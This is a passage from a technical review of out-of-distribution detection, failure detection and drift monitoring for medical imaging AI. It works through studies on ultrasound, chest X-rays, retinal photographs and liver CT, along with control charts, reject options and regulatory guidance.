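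Bernhardt and colleagues used a simulation to show that accurate probabilities don't guarantee good failure detection. In one model, the confidence equalled the chance of being right. The other gave the same answers but squeezed every confidence into the range from 0.9 to 1. Its calibration error was 0.45, against 0.02 for the first model. Both had an AUROC of 0.82 for finding errors, because squeezing the confidences didn't change their order.

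Softmax has done worse in later work on segmentation, but this doesn't overturn the results on classifiers. A classifier's top probability directly measures its confidence in a single diagnosis. Averaging over millions of voxels, most of them far from the organ's edge, gives a much weaker measure of confidence in a segmentation.

### Fetal ultrasound: the task and the kind of change

Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* how much the two goals can differ. Their main classifier sorts fetal ultrasound images into four standard views: abdomen, brain, thigh bone and chest. They also trained classifiers on the same images to predict the scanner model, the type of ultrasound image and the mother's body mass index group. Combining these four tasks with eight ways of measuring uncertainty and five random starting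 points gave 160 models.

The researchers then used each model's uncertainty as an OOD detector. For images from other hospitals, including some taken in Africa with less advanced scanners, the scanner classifiers were nearly always the best detectors, probably because learning to tell scanners apart had made their features sensitive to texture and noise. For images of other parts of the fetus from the original collection, the view classifiers were best by far, since they had learned about anatomy. For other body parts from a second hospital, where both the anatomy and the equipment differed, the scanner classifiers were slightly better.

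The main view classifier was less accurate on images from the other hospitals, and least accurate on the African ones. When Wong and colleagues withheld its answers in the most uncertain cases, the remaining answers were generally more accurate if the uncertainty came from the view classifier itself than if it came from the best detectors of those unfamiliar images. A scanner classifier can detect that an image came from an unfamiliar machine, but it isn't trained to judge whether a brain is easy to tell from an abdomen in that image.

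They conclude that the right detector depends on what the hospital will use it for. A hospital that wants to know when its images have changed enough to justify retraining should choose the method that best detects OOD images. If the hospital wants to send doubtful cases to a doctor, it should choose the method that leaves the fewest errors among the cases the model handles alone.

### Can a detector be learned at all?

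Some theorists have asked whether OOD detection is possible even in principle, because a detector usually learns from familiar images alone but must separate them from images it has never seen. Fang and Li (2024) study this question in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, using the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Roughly, a task is learnable in this sense if some algorithm, given enough examples, will very probably come close to the best possible result, no matter which allowed distribution the data come from. Fang and Li prove that OOD detection is not learnable in several scenarios.

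Suppose two hospitals buy the same chest X-ray model with the same detector, trained on the same adult films. One hospital's unfamiliar images are children's films, and the other's are adult films from a new scanner. The best detector for children's films may be a poor one for films from a new scanner, and the training films don't indicate which detector a hospital will need. Anthony and Kamnitsas had the same problem when choosing a layer.

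Fang and Li note, however, that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice, and they give other conditions under which detection can be learned. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where the same number of examples must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the number can vary by case. Under the non-uniform definition, several negative results become positive, and Garov and Chaudhuri provide algorithms for the learnable cases.

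This is less useful to a hospital than to a theorist, because the hospital would have to know which case it is in to know whether it has enough data. Neither result can replace testing a detector on the kinds of change the hospital expects.

### Do the usual methods answer the wrong question?

A feature distance measures whether an image has unusual features, and a softmax score measures whether the model is unsure which label to choose. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution, and that small improvements to these methods cannot fix this.

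Their experiments use everyday images and text. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54, because the training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats. To find out how well any feature-based method could do, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate the two groups. With the largest network they tried, its AUROC on a hard test was still more than 0.05 below the perfect score of 1.

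Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. The settings that gave Woodland and colleagues their gains from shrinking the features might therefore not suit another hospital.

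Li and colleagues also examine the usual remedies:

- **Ensembles and similar methods** measure uncertainty about the model's weights. This shrinks as the training set grows, although a larger training set doesn't make unfamiliar images disappear.
- **Outlier exposure** improved the detection of most new classes, but it cut accuracy by more than 10 points on familiar classes whose images had changed in appearance.
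- **An "other" class** worked only when the training examples resembled what came later. Examples of cups and skyscrapers helped a network reject bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.
- **Generative models** estimate how probable an image is among familiar images, but not how probable it is among unfamiliar ones.

To illustrate the last point, suppose each image is a single number. Familiar values are normally distributed with a mean of 0, unfamiliar values are normally distributed with a mean of 2, and both have a variance of 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally improbable among familiar images, so a perfect model of familiar images gives them the same score. To tell them apart, we need to divide a value's probability among unfamiliar images by its probability among familiar ones. For a value x, this ratio is exp(2x − 2), which is 7.4 at x = 2 and 0.0025 at x = −2, so only the value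 of 2 is suspicious. But computing the ratio requires knowing what the unfamiliar images look like.

Medical results support much of this. Berger and colleagues found that fractures overlapped with the familiar chest findings in a classifier's features, much as the dogs did with the cats. But the conclusion that these methods are unfit for detecting new classes is too strong for medicine. Dippel and colleagues' detectors for stomach and colon biopsies worked well on rare diseases after training on tissue from other organs. Roy and colleagues improved the detection of unseen skin conditions by training on different rare ones. Both teams chose training examples close to what a clinic would encounter. Li and colleagues accept that this can work but consider it unrealistic in many settings. A hospital department encounters a narrower range of unexpected inputs than a self-driving car, which is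 one of their examples.

The objection is also much weaker if the aim is to catch mistakes. Uncertainty about the label is a poor measure of whether an image is unfamiliar, but it is close to what a failure detector should measure. A low confidence score for an ambiguous but familiar mole counts as a false alarm in OOD detection, even though it is a useful warning about the diagnosis. This probably explains why softmax did so well in the 2022 classifier studies, which tested detection of the model's errors.

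Li and colleagues add that developers often have to choose between detecting a change and handling it. They would rather have a model that works on images from a different hospital than one that only flags them. The liver model at MD Anderson largely did work on such images, since its outlines were just as good on average for scans from elsewhere.

### Correct but untested

Even if models often read unfamiliar images correctly, the best argument for keeping OOD detection alongside failure detection is that doctors need evidence to trust a result. When a result appears, nobody yet knows whether it is right, so that evidence has to come from measurements of how often the model is right on similar images. No such measurements exist for an image outside the validated scope, even if the output happens to be correct.

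Until the three readers rated the outlines of the external liver scans, nobody could have known that 95 of the 100 were good. A flag on those scans would have been wrong as a prediction of failure but reasonable as a warning that the model was untested on such scans. A probable failure needs someone to correct that patient's outline, while an untested source needs someone to check a sample of its scans. If the results are good, the hospital can stop flagging that source.

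Failure detectors also need this kind of evidence. Bennett and colleagues set the threshold for Pairwise Surface DSC using scans from three sites. The threshold passed 88% of good outlines on the internal test but only 77% on the external one. The AUROC was no lower on the external scans, so the measure still ranked the outlines well, but the threshold no longer suited them. A low failure score is therefore weaker evidence that the outline is good when the scan is unfamiliar. The researchers warn that updating the model could also make the thresholds unreliable.

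This argument supports checking whether an image is within the validated scope, which an unfamiliarity score measures only roughly. For a new hospital, scanner or age group, the information stored with the image is often a better guide. A score is more useful for unrecorded differences, such as the patient's large tumour and missing parts of the liver. Even then, a high score is a reason to check the outline, and estimating the chance that the outline is wrong requires a test on real failures.

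## Can a hospital notice a change by watching many images over time?

A change too small to make any single image look unfamiliar can still show up in the average score of many images. Suppose a scanner upgrade raises every image's unfamiliarity score by 0.3 standard deviations. A detector that used to flag 5% of images now flags about 9%, and nobody can tell which flags are due to the upgrade. But the average of n independent scores has a standard deviation of only σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of single scores. For 100 images that is 0.1σ, so the upgrade shifts the average by three times the average's standard deviation. For 400 images, the shift is six times the average's standard deviation.

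The gain is smaller when the images are not independent, as with neighbouring slices from one patient's CT scan. Averaging also hides rare unusual images. One knee X-ray among 100 chest films barely changes the mean, so a hospital still needs to check each image.

A hospital could track accuracy directly if it knew the correct diagnoses, but these often arrive late. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* says that charts that need prompt diagnoses don't suit breast screening for this reason. It instead compares the distribution of the AI's outputs with a known reference distribution. One way to do this is histogram intersection, which takes the smaller of the old and new shares in each score band and adds them up. If 70%, 20% and 10% of scores used to be low, medium and high, and the shares are now 50%, 30% and 20%, the overlap is 50 + 20 + 10 = 80%.

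### Comparing two batches

An overlap of 80% could reflect a real change or chance. A two-sample test calculates the p-value, which is the probability that two batches from the same source would differ by at least as much as these do. Researchers usually declare a change when the p-value is below 0.05, so a hospital that ran the test every month would get a false alarm about once every 20 months.

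The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two batches of images using one number per image, such as a model's pneumonia score. At every possible cut-off, it finds the share of each batch that falls below, and its result is the largest gap between the two shares. With two batches of 100 images, a gap of 0.15 could easily be luck, because the limit at the 5% significance level is about 0.19. With two batches of 500, the limit is about 0.09, so the same gap is strong evidence of a change.

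Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole lists of features. It uses a similarity function k, which is close to 1 for two images with similar features and close to 0 for two very different ones:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If both batches come from the same source, old images resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. The software estimates how large a value chance can produce by pooling all the images, repeatedly splitting them at random into two groups, and recalculating the result each time. If 9 of 999 random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + 9)/(1 + 999) = 0.01.

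A classifier-based test trains a network to tell old images from new ones, then measures its accuracy on images held back from training. If nothing has changed, the network should be right about half the time. With 1,000 held-back images, half old and half new, an accuracy above about 53% is unlikely to be luck. The drawback, as Roschewitz and colleagues point out, is that every batch requires training a new network. DIsoN applies the same idea to one image at a time.

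### Chest X-rays when COVID-19 arrived

The COVID-19 pandemic caused a real drift with a known date. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. From March 2020, hazy patches in both lungs went from uncommon to common, and fewer people came to hospital with other illnesses.

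The researchers used a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test to compare 500 films from one period of at least 30 days with 500 from an earlier period. They represented each film by 512 features from an autoencoder and the 14 outputs of a disease classifier. The test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave after a delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over its findings, barely changed.

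So the images changed without a fall in this measure of accuracy. That is limited reassurance, because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the average couldn't measure how well the classifier handled it. AUROC can also stay stable when a threshold no longer works, as in Grampian. When Kore and colleagues simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, the averaged measures moved by less than 3%, while the scores for individual findings were more sensitive.

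Drift detection can also reveal that an accuracy check is out of date. Suppose a hospital checks the AI's results for 90 men and 10 women each month, to match its mix of patients, and the false-alarm rate is 8% for men and 20% for women. The check gives an overall rate of 9.2%. If women later make up 90% of patients, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the check will still give 9.2% until somebody changes the sample.

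### How many images does a test need?

Batches of 500 films were enough to detect the change caused by COVID-19, but subtler changes required far larger batches. Kore and colleagues simulated a rise in the share of men by replacing part of the new batch with films from extra male patients. With 500 films per batch, the test missed the change even when these films made up half the batch. With 4,000 films per batch, it detected the change once they made up 40%.

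The test was also more sensitive to some age groups than others. In a batch of 4,000 films, replacing 5% with films from patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger it, but it took 30% with films from patients over 65. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Koch and colleagues studied the question with 130,486 photographs of the retina from a Californian screening programme for diabetic eye disease. They compared a classifier-based test, a version of MMD with a trained similarity function, and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the diagnostic model's outputs. The classifier-based test did best overall. The table shows how often it detected four changes after training on 1,000 images from each period, depending on how many further images it had for the test itself:

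| All new images come from | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who also have other eye diseases | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| The lowest readable quality grade | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| A single ethnic group | 39% | 72% | 84% | 93% |
| Women | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The researchers allowed a 5% false-alarm rate, so false alarms alone would produce the figures for women. Detecting that change 79% of the time took 30,000 training images. A clinic taking 100 photographs a day would need 300 days to collect that many. But 150 images from each period were enough to detect photographs too poor to read, which were absent from the original data.

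These changes were also extreme, because every new image came from the group in question. When Koch and colleagues made low-quality images more common without removing the others, detection rates fell. A real clinic whose patients change gradually would need larger batches than the table suggests.

Missing the shift towards women would have done little harm here, because the diagnostic model caught 66% of eye disease needing referral in both sexes. The figure ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, so a change in the ethnic mix could matter a great deal. The most easily detected shift in the table was towards patients with other eye diseases. The model caught 82% of disease needing referral in these patients, compared with 58% in patients without other eye diseases. Its overall accuracy was lower in patients with other eye diseases, so whether the shift counts as harmful depends on the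 measure.

### Control charts

A two-sample test compares two fixed batches of images. Hospitals need to check for changes every day, and they can do this with a control chart, a tool from factory quality control. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes it as a plot of a summary statistic over time, with limits around its normal range. A point outside the limits suggests a special cause, such as new equipment, rather than ordinary variation, and staff then look for the cause. Narrower limits detect real changes sooner but produce more false alarms.

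The common three-sigma chart sets its limits at three standard deviations above and below the mean. If the daily values follow a normal distribution, a false alarm occurs about once every 370 days.

A chart this simple might have detected the Grampian software upgrade. Suppose a machine images 50 women a day and the AI recalls 10% of them. The number of recalls averages 5 a day, with a standard deviation of about 2.1, so the upper limit is 11.4. If the recall rate jumps to 30%, the average rises to 15, and the chart would probably raise an alarm on the first day.

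Smaller changes call for a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up the daily deviations. If xᵢ is the value on day i and μ₀ is the normal mean, the chart keeps two running totals:

S⁺ᵢ = max(0, S⁺ᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k)

S⁻ᵢ = min(0, S⁻ᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ + k)

The allowance k keeps small fluctuations from adding up, and the chart raises an alarm when S⁺ > h or S⁻ < −h. Common settings are k = 0.5σ and h = 4σ, where σ is now the standard deviation of the daily mean.

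Suppose the daily mean rises by 1σ and stays there. Each day adds 1σ − 0.5σ = 0.5σ to the upper total. It reaches exactly 4σ on day 8 and 4.5σ on day 9, when the alarm goes off. The daily mean never reaches the three-sigma line.

Real daily means are noisy, so the three-sigma chart would eventually raise an alarm too, but it would take about 44 days on average, compared with about 8 for CUSUM. However, CUSUM raises more false alarms, roughly one every 168 days at these settings.

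### The FDA laboratory's study

Zamzmi and colleagues, most of them at a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory, combined a three-sigma rule for single images with a CUSUM chart for the stream of images. For chest X-rays, they trained a network to separate healthy films from abnormal ones and averaged its internal features over the training films. They compared each new film's features with this average by cosine similarity, as ZIO does for pathology slides. The software flags an image whose similarity is more than three standard deviations from the training mean. The researchers also tried the Mahalanobis distance, which generally did slightly worse. They had found that basic statistics such as an image's mean brightness were not enough to tell chest films from other medical images.

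The table gives the results for single images:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axial CT slices (across the body) | CT slices in other directions | 0.980 | 0.884 |
| Chest X-rays | CT, MRI, ultrasound and bone X-rays | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Adults' chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 0.854 | 0.851 |
| Chest X-rays from one US collection | Chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital | 0.852 | 0.826 |

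The CT sensitivity comes from the paper's abstract, but the results tables give 0.985. The CT test was also easier in one respect, because the network had trained on labelled examples of both kinds of slice. When the researchers took the features from an autoencoder instead, the rule caught only 1.4% of the unfamiliar slices.

The detector flagged Spanish films almost as often as children's films, although adults make up the great majority of the Spanish collection. The children's films also came from a different source from the adults' films. Much of the detector's apparent ability to recognise children may therefore come from recognising another hospital's images. Zamzmi and colleagues warn against attributing an alarm to the patients' age, because the site or the imaging technique could also be responsible.

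At these rates, single-image flags would be hard to use. If 4 of a day's 100 chest films were of children, the detector would catch three or four of them and also flag about 14 adults.

The researchers had no record of real drift, so they simulated 60 days with 100 images a day and charted the daily average similarity. In the first month, at most 1% of each day's images were unfamiliar. In the second month, the share rose to 3–5% for the CT slices and the children's films, and to 2–4% for images that were not chest X-rays.

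For the CT slices, CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. The three-sigma chart raised one on day 34 but stayed within its limits on most later days. For images that were not chest X-rays, CUSUM raised an alarm on the first day of the change, while the daily averages mostly stayed inside the three-sigma limits. CUSUM detected the increase in children's films within a day, but it had raised false alarms before the number of these films increased.

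Suppose each unfamiliar image scores five image-level standard deviations below the mean. If four of a day's 100 images are unfamiliar, they lower the daily mean by 0.2 of those standard deviations, which is two standard deviations of the daily mean. That drop is inside the three-sigma limits, but if it repeats daily, the CUSUM chart accumulates 1.5σ a day and raises an alarm on the third day.

The paper's rule for the lower alarm is S⁻ > h. Since S⁻ is never positive, this alarm could never go off, and the rule should be S⁻ < −h. The mistake affects the more important of the two totals, because cosine similarity falls when images are unfamiliar.

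All the simulated drifts mixed a few clearly different images into an ordinary stream. Zamzmi and colleagues did not test a slight change to every image, such as one a software update might cause, although CUSUM should be most useful for that kind of change. They also did not measure whether any diagnostic model became less accurate.

### Finding out what kind of change it is

An alarm is of limited use until staff know its cause, because the remedy for one kind of shift can do harm if applied to another. If a disease has become more common, a developer can adjust the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives a film a 30% probability of pneumonia, and the share of films with pneumonia has risen from 4% to 20%. The odds of disease have risen sixfold, from 4/96 to 20/80. Multiplying the film's odds of 30/70, or 0.43, by six gives 2.57, which is a probability of 72%.

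Now suppose that pneumonia has not become more common, but a new scanner has raised a healthy patient's score from 10% to 30%. The same adjustment would increase it further, to 72%. The right response would be to correct the images or retrain the model, and neither would help if the disease had become more common.

Roschewitz and colleagues designed a procedure to tell the two apart without any new diagnoses:

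1. Compare a new batch with a labelled reference set, using Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the model's outputs and MMD on image features.
2. If either comparison shows a difference, estimate from the outputs how common the disease now is.
3. Resample the reference set so that the disease is equally common there.
4. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, the cause is prevalence shift.
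5. If the difference remains, the appearance of the images has changed. Compare the outputs again as well. If they differed before the resampling and no longer do, the disease has also changed in frequency.

The procedure uses both comparisons because each is better at detecting different kinds of change. With 1,000 chest films, the feature test detected every simulated change in scanner mix or sex ratio, but only 65% of changes in how common pneumonia was. The combined test detected nearly all of them. The best features came from a network trained without labels on everyday photographs.

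With about 500 chest X-rays, mammograms or retinal photographs, the procedure correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of changes in appearance, and 75% of cases where both had changed. It can't distinguish a new scanner from new patients, since both alter the images. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding information from the patient and scanner records. The simulated shifts did not include a new disease such as COVID-19.

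Some changes do not affect the images or the AI's outputs. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the views of an expert group hosted by the British medicines regulator. One example is a revision of the criteria for diagnosing a disease. This changes the correct answer for some patients but not their images or the AI's outputs, so only newly labelled cases can reveal the problem. The group recommends considering a drift's speed, size, cause and effect before deciding how to respond.

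### Alarms without harm

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) constructed changes that a monitor should detect but that could not affect the diagnosis. The last layer of a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If an output is 2h₁ − h₂, adding 1 to h₁ and 2 to h₂ leaves it unchanged. The researchers shifted the features of two chest X-ray classifiers in this way, leaving all 18 outputs the same. MMD raised an alarm in all six tests when applied to the features and in none when applied to the outputs.

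They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and changes in brightness. The feature monitor raised an alarm for 97% of the combinations of classifier and alteration, and the output monitor for 52%. They measured harm by the increase in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, coded as 1 or 0. The shift in the average output probability predicted this harm best. The feature monitor predicted it no better than assuming the average harm from other kinds of alteration.

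However, a feature-based measure, rather than output monitoring, best predicted the loss in AUROC. The two classifiers also fell short of the researchers' minimum AUROC of 0.75, scoring 0.73 and 0.71 on unaltered images. Two other networks that exceeded 0.75 gave the same result in the tests where the outputs could not change.

### Monitoring in hospitals

The most detailed recent account of live monitoring comes from the Mayo Clinic in the United States, which runs 17 radiology programs of its own more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes control charts of how often each program runs and two-sample tests on scanner settings and patient characteristics. The monitoring software also sends an alert when a new scanner model appears.

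Some of the most useful alarms came from missing scans rather than unfamiliar images. The weekly count for a program that maps nerve fibres in the brain fell to zero because someone had changed the description of an MRI series, so the system stopped sending those scans to the program. A prostate program also stopped receiving scans after changes to the computer systems.

A third case did involve new scanners. A program that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more and more often during 2024. When it failed, specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median time to finish a case rose from 19 to 44 minutes. Each failure looked unique to the staff who investigated it until Cook and colleagues pooled the cases for an annual review. They found that many came from new photon-counting CT scanners, which often produce larger images and thinner slices. They then stopped sending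 the program images above 512 by 512 pixels or slices under 0.5 mm. These failures were easy to notice because the program produced no outline at all. Wrong outlines would have been harder to catch with the same charts.

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes an example of live monitoring from outside imaging. Clalit Health Services uses a model to predict which patients will need hospital care, and in mid-2023, monitoring of the model's inputs detected a shift in the results of one blood test. The shift apparently mattered little because the model gave that test little weight.

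Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, came closer to monitoring image features in hospitals. They installed a platform at two British hospital trusts and ran past chest X-rays through two commercial AI programs as if they were arriving live. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

At one trust, the platform used a form of the Mahalanobis distance to flag 78 of 898 films as outliers. Most of the flagged films had faults such as poor positioning. But Luis and colleagues set the threshold near the 90th percentile of these same films' scores, so it would have flagged somewhat under 10% of them whatever their quality. The result therefore can't be used to predict how many alarms a fixed threshold would raise later.

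The platform also used a CUSUM chart that adjusts for each patient's age and sex. Suppose the AI normally reports a finding in 10% of similar patients, and the hospital wants to detect a doubling of the odds, which would raise the rate to 18.2%. Each positive result adds log(0.182/0.1) = 0.60 to the total, and each negative one adds log(0.818/0.9) = −0.10. The total tends to fall while the true rate is 10% and to rise if it is 18.2%.

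Four findings across the two programs triggered an alarm, two because the AI reported them more often than expected and two because it reported them less often. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of these alarms may be due to chance. They set each chart to have about a 5% risk of a false alarm, so 40 such charts would produce two false alarms on average.

The study has no equivalent results for the other trust because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the data were gone before the researchers extracted them. A hospital with the same 30-day limit could not have traced the Mayo failures, which became clear only when staff compared many months of cases.

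## What happens when a detector runs in a working clinic?

A detector in routine use creates work, because somebody has to look at every image it flags. The liver CT test at the MD Anderson Cancer Center gives real counts. The best score there, Pairwise Surface DSC, caught every failed outline, with a specificity of 0.88 on internal scans and 0.77 on scans from other sites. In numbers of scans, that means:

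| | Internal scans | External scans |
|---|---|---|
| Scans tested | 400 | 100 |
| Failed outlines flagged | 13 | 5 |
| Good outlines flagged | 46 | 22 |
| All flags | 59 | 27 |
| Share of scans flagged | 15% | 27% |
| Flags that are correct | 22% | 19% |

Staff would open 59 internal outlines to find the 13 that needed major editing, so nearly four in five flags would be false alarms. Reviewing them would be much less work than checking all 400. The voxel-by-voxel ensemble score would have flagged about 153 of the same scans and missed three failures.

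Whether 59 flags are too many depends on how quickly they arrive. Bennett and colleagues found 892 patients with suitable liver scans in six months, or about 149 a month. If each patient had one scan, the detector would raise about 22 flags a month, roughly one each working day, and about five of them would be correct.

Improving the model makes each flag less likely to be correct. If the liver model failed on 1% of scans instead of 3% and the detector performed as before, 1,000 scans would produce 10 correct flags and about 119 false ones. Only 8% of flags would be correct, although patients would be safer.

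### Setting a threshold and keeping it current

Bennett and colleagues chose each threshold by maximising Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Calculating sensitivity requires a set of known failures, and the researchers used 52. At the failure rate of the internal test, a radiologist would have to review about 1,600 scans to find that many, which would take more than 50 hours at two minutes per scan. The search would take longer for a better model because it fails less often.

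In the internal test, Youden's J also implicitly gives one missed failure the same weight as about 30 false alarms, because each failure caught raises sensitivity by 1/13 and each false alarm lowers specificity by 1/387. A hospital might want a higher ratio if it plans surgery from these outlines, or accept a lower one if it uses them for research.

The failures need to come from the hospital's own scans because scores shift between sites. The scans used to set the threshold came from two scanner manufacturers and had a median slice thickness of 3 mm, while the external scans came from six manufacturers and had a median of 2 mm. The detector flagged good outlines about twice as often in the external scans. A hospital with no known failures can still flag a fixed share of its scans, but it will not know what share of failures the detector catches.

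A threshold also applies to only one version of the model. The threshold for Pairwise Surface DSC was 0.0033, so the detector flags a scan when, averaged over all pairs of outlines, more than about one surface point in 300 is over 2 mm from the other outline. If the developer retrained the five copies of the model and they agreed twice as closely, a failure that used to score 0.005 might score 0.0025 and go unflagged. Bennett and colleagues warn that hospitals may have to collect failures again after each update.

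### The reject option

Some devices withhold their output when a check fails, instead of showing it with a warning. Researchers call this classification with a reject option. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow and names two main measures: accuracy on the accepted inputs and the share of inputs rejected.

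The accuracy of the released outlines and the share withheld can each mislead when reported alone. If the liver model withheld every flagged outline, all the remaining outlines would be good on both the internal and the external scans. Reporting only this accuracy would hide that the model had withheld outlines for 15% of scans in one group and 27% in the other.

Rejecting more images can also make a weaker device look better. Device A reads all 1,000 images and gets 900 right, or 90%. Device B rejects 200 and gets 760 of the other 800 right, or 95%. A fair comparison would let A reject its 200 least certain images too. If those included 70 of its 100 errors, A would get 770 of the remaining 800 right, or 96%, and would be the better device.

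The patients behind the refused images still need a diagnosis. If the device accepts a share c of images and is right on a share a of them, and clinicians are right on a share h of the rest, the overall accuracy is:

c · a + (1 − c) · h

Device B accepts 80% of images and is right on 95% of those. If clinicians are right on 70% of the images it refuses, overall accuracy is (0.8 × 0.95) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.90, the same as device A achieves without refusing any. Clinicians may be less accurate on refused images than they usually are, because those images are often difficult for people too.

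Bondi and colleagues' system detects animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. It defers to a person when the model's score falls between two thresholds. They chose the thresholds to maximise the joint accuracy of person and model while capping the share of deferred images. On past data, people were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. Always choosing correctly between the two would have raised accuracy to 99.4%.

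Eye screening offers examples of better reporting. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a digest of FDA records, describes a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The program gives one of three results: disease detected, disease not detected or insufficient quality. The main measures in its study were sensitivity, specificity and "diagnosability", or how often the program could give an answer.

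For another retinal program, Innolitics lists an "imageability" of 99.1% alongside the accuracy figures. The program's study enrolled 531 people, but only 462 were fully analysable in one of its two analyses. Refusals of under 1% can't explain a loss of 13%, so readers would also need to know why the others weren't fully analysable.

### Input checks in marketed devices

Milvue's SmartChest, a marketed product, includes a simple input check. The software looks for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lungs in frontal chest X-rays of patients aged 18 or over, so that radiologists can read urgent films first. According to its 2024 FDA clearance summary, it returns "NOT PROCESSED" for chest images outside its intended use, such as side views or images of patients under 18. It also reports how many images it received and how many it processed.

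The summary doesn't explain how SmartChest recognises a side view. The program could read the image header or use a trained classifier, as VinDr-CXR did in Vietnam. The summary gives sensitivity and specificity for 300 test cases per finding, but not how often the program returned "NOT PROCESSED".

SmartChest does not reorder the reading list, so the hospital decides what happens to an unprocessed film. If the film keeps its place in the queue, a child with a collapsed lung could wait as long as the child in the Royal College's head-scan example.

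A check like this covers patient age and type of view, two parts of the validated scope that a manufacturer can write down. It would not catch an adult's frontal film that came from an unfamiliar scanner or showed a disease absent from the training data.

Public documents don't show how many products also contain a learned OOD detector. Three web searches for FDA summaries that mention OOD detection or input checks found no description of such a detector. But the searches returned mostly short extracts, and a manufacturer may include a detector without describing it in a public summary.

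The largest recent review doesn't answer the question either. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) searched 1,105 FDA summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025 for words such as "robustness", "bias" and "traceability", but not for any term for OOD detection. They found evidence about robustness in 299 summaries, which is 27% of the total and 58% of the 519 they analysed in detail. Their definition of robustness includes uncertainty estimates and tests on images from varied equipment, but most of the evidence concerned whether a device gives the same result when a measurement is repeated.

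Salih and colleagues found evidence of traceability, which includes quality control, logging and continuous evaluation, in only 43 summaries. They point out that a product may have these features even if its public documents don't mention them. A hospital that wants to know whether a product checks its inputs will therefore often have to ask the manufacturer.

### The Royal College's monitoring guidance

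The Royal College of Radiologists' March 2026 guidance on monitoring AI after deployment relies mainly on records and audits, and it does not ask departments to install an OOD detector. It recommends four steps:

1. List every AI device in the department, including its current software version and when that version was installed.
2. Decide what to monitor: whether staff use the tool as intended, whether it receives and processes all the relevant images, and whether its findings are accurate.
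3. Collect data, such as how often the AI and radiologists disagree, and compare results across scanners and image-processing software.
4. Act on problems by reporting incidents and working with the manufacturer, which may need to recalibrate or retrain the model.

The guidance also lists questions for suppliers, including how they watch for data drift and whether they retest performance after updates or when hospitals introduce new scanners.

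An appendix explains how to audit a tool that detects pneumothorax on chest X-rays. The audit begins in shadow mode, in which the AI runs but clinicians can't see its results. Staff search the radiologists' reports for pneumothorax, compare them with the AI's findings and have an expert review the disagreements. They can then calculate the enhanced detection rate, which is the share of confirmed cases that the AI found and the original report missed. Staff repeat the audit once the tool is live, and again at intervals to look for drift.

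The guidance suggests, as an example, a targeted review if disagreement rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits. If each audit covers 100 cases, that rise is from three disagreements to eight and could easily be chance, but a rise from 9 to 24 in audits of 300 cases would be hard to attribute to chance.

The audit counts a film as a true negative when the AI and the report agree that there is no pneumothorax, so nobody would look again at a film where both missed one. In *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*, Hall (2026) interviewed Nina Kottler of Mosaic Clinical Technologies about an approach that could reduce this problem. Her team uses language models to extract findings from radiology reports and compare them with the AI's output on a large scale. Radiologists can then check a sample of the agreements as well as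 the disagreements.

Another appendix gives one example of a scanner update and one of an AI update. The scanner example is the Grampian mammography upgrade, after which, according to the guidance, a live tool's recall rate tripled to nearly 50%. This appears to merge two results. The Grampian researchers used past images, and the recall rate was nearly 50% with the vendor's preset threshold but tripled with the recalculated one.

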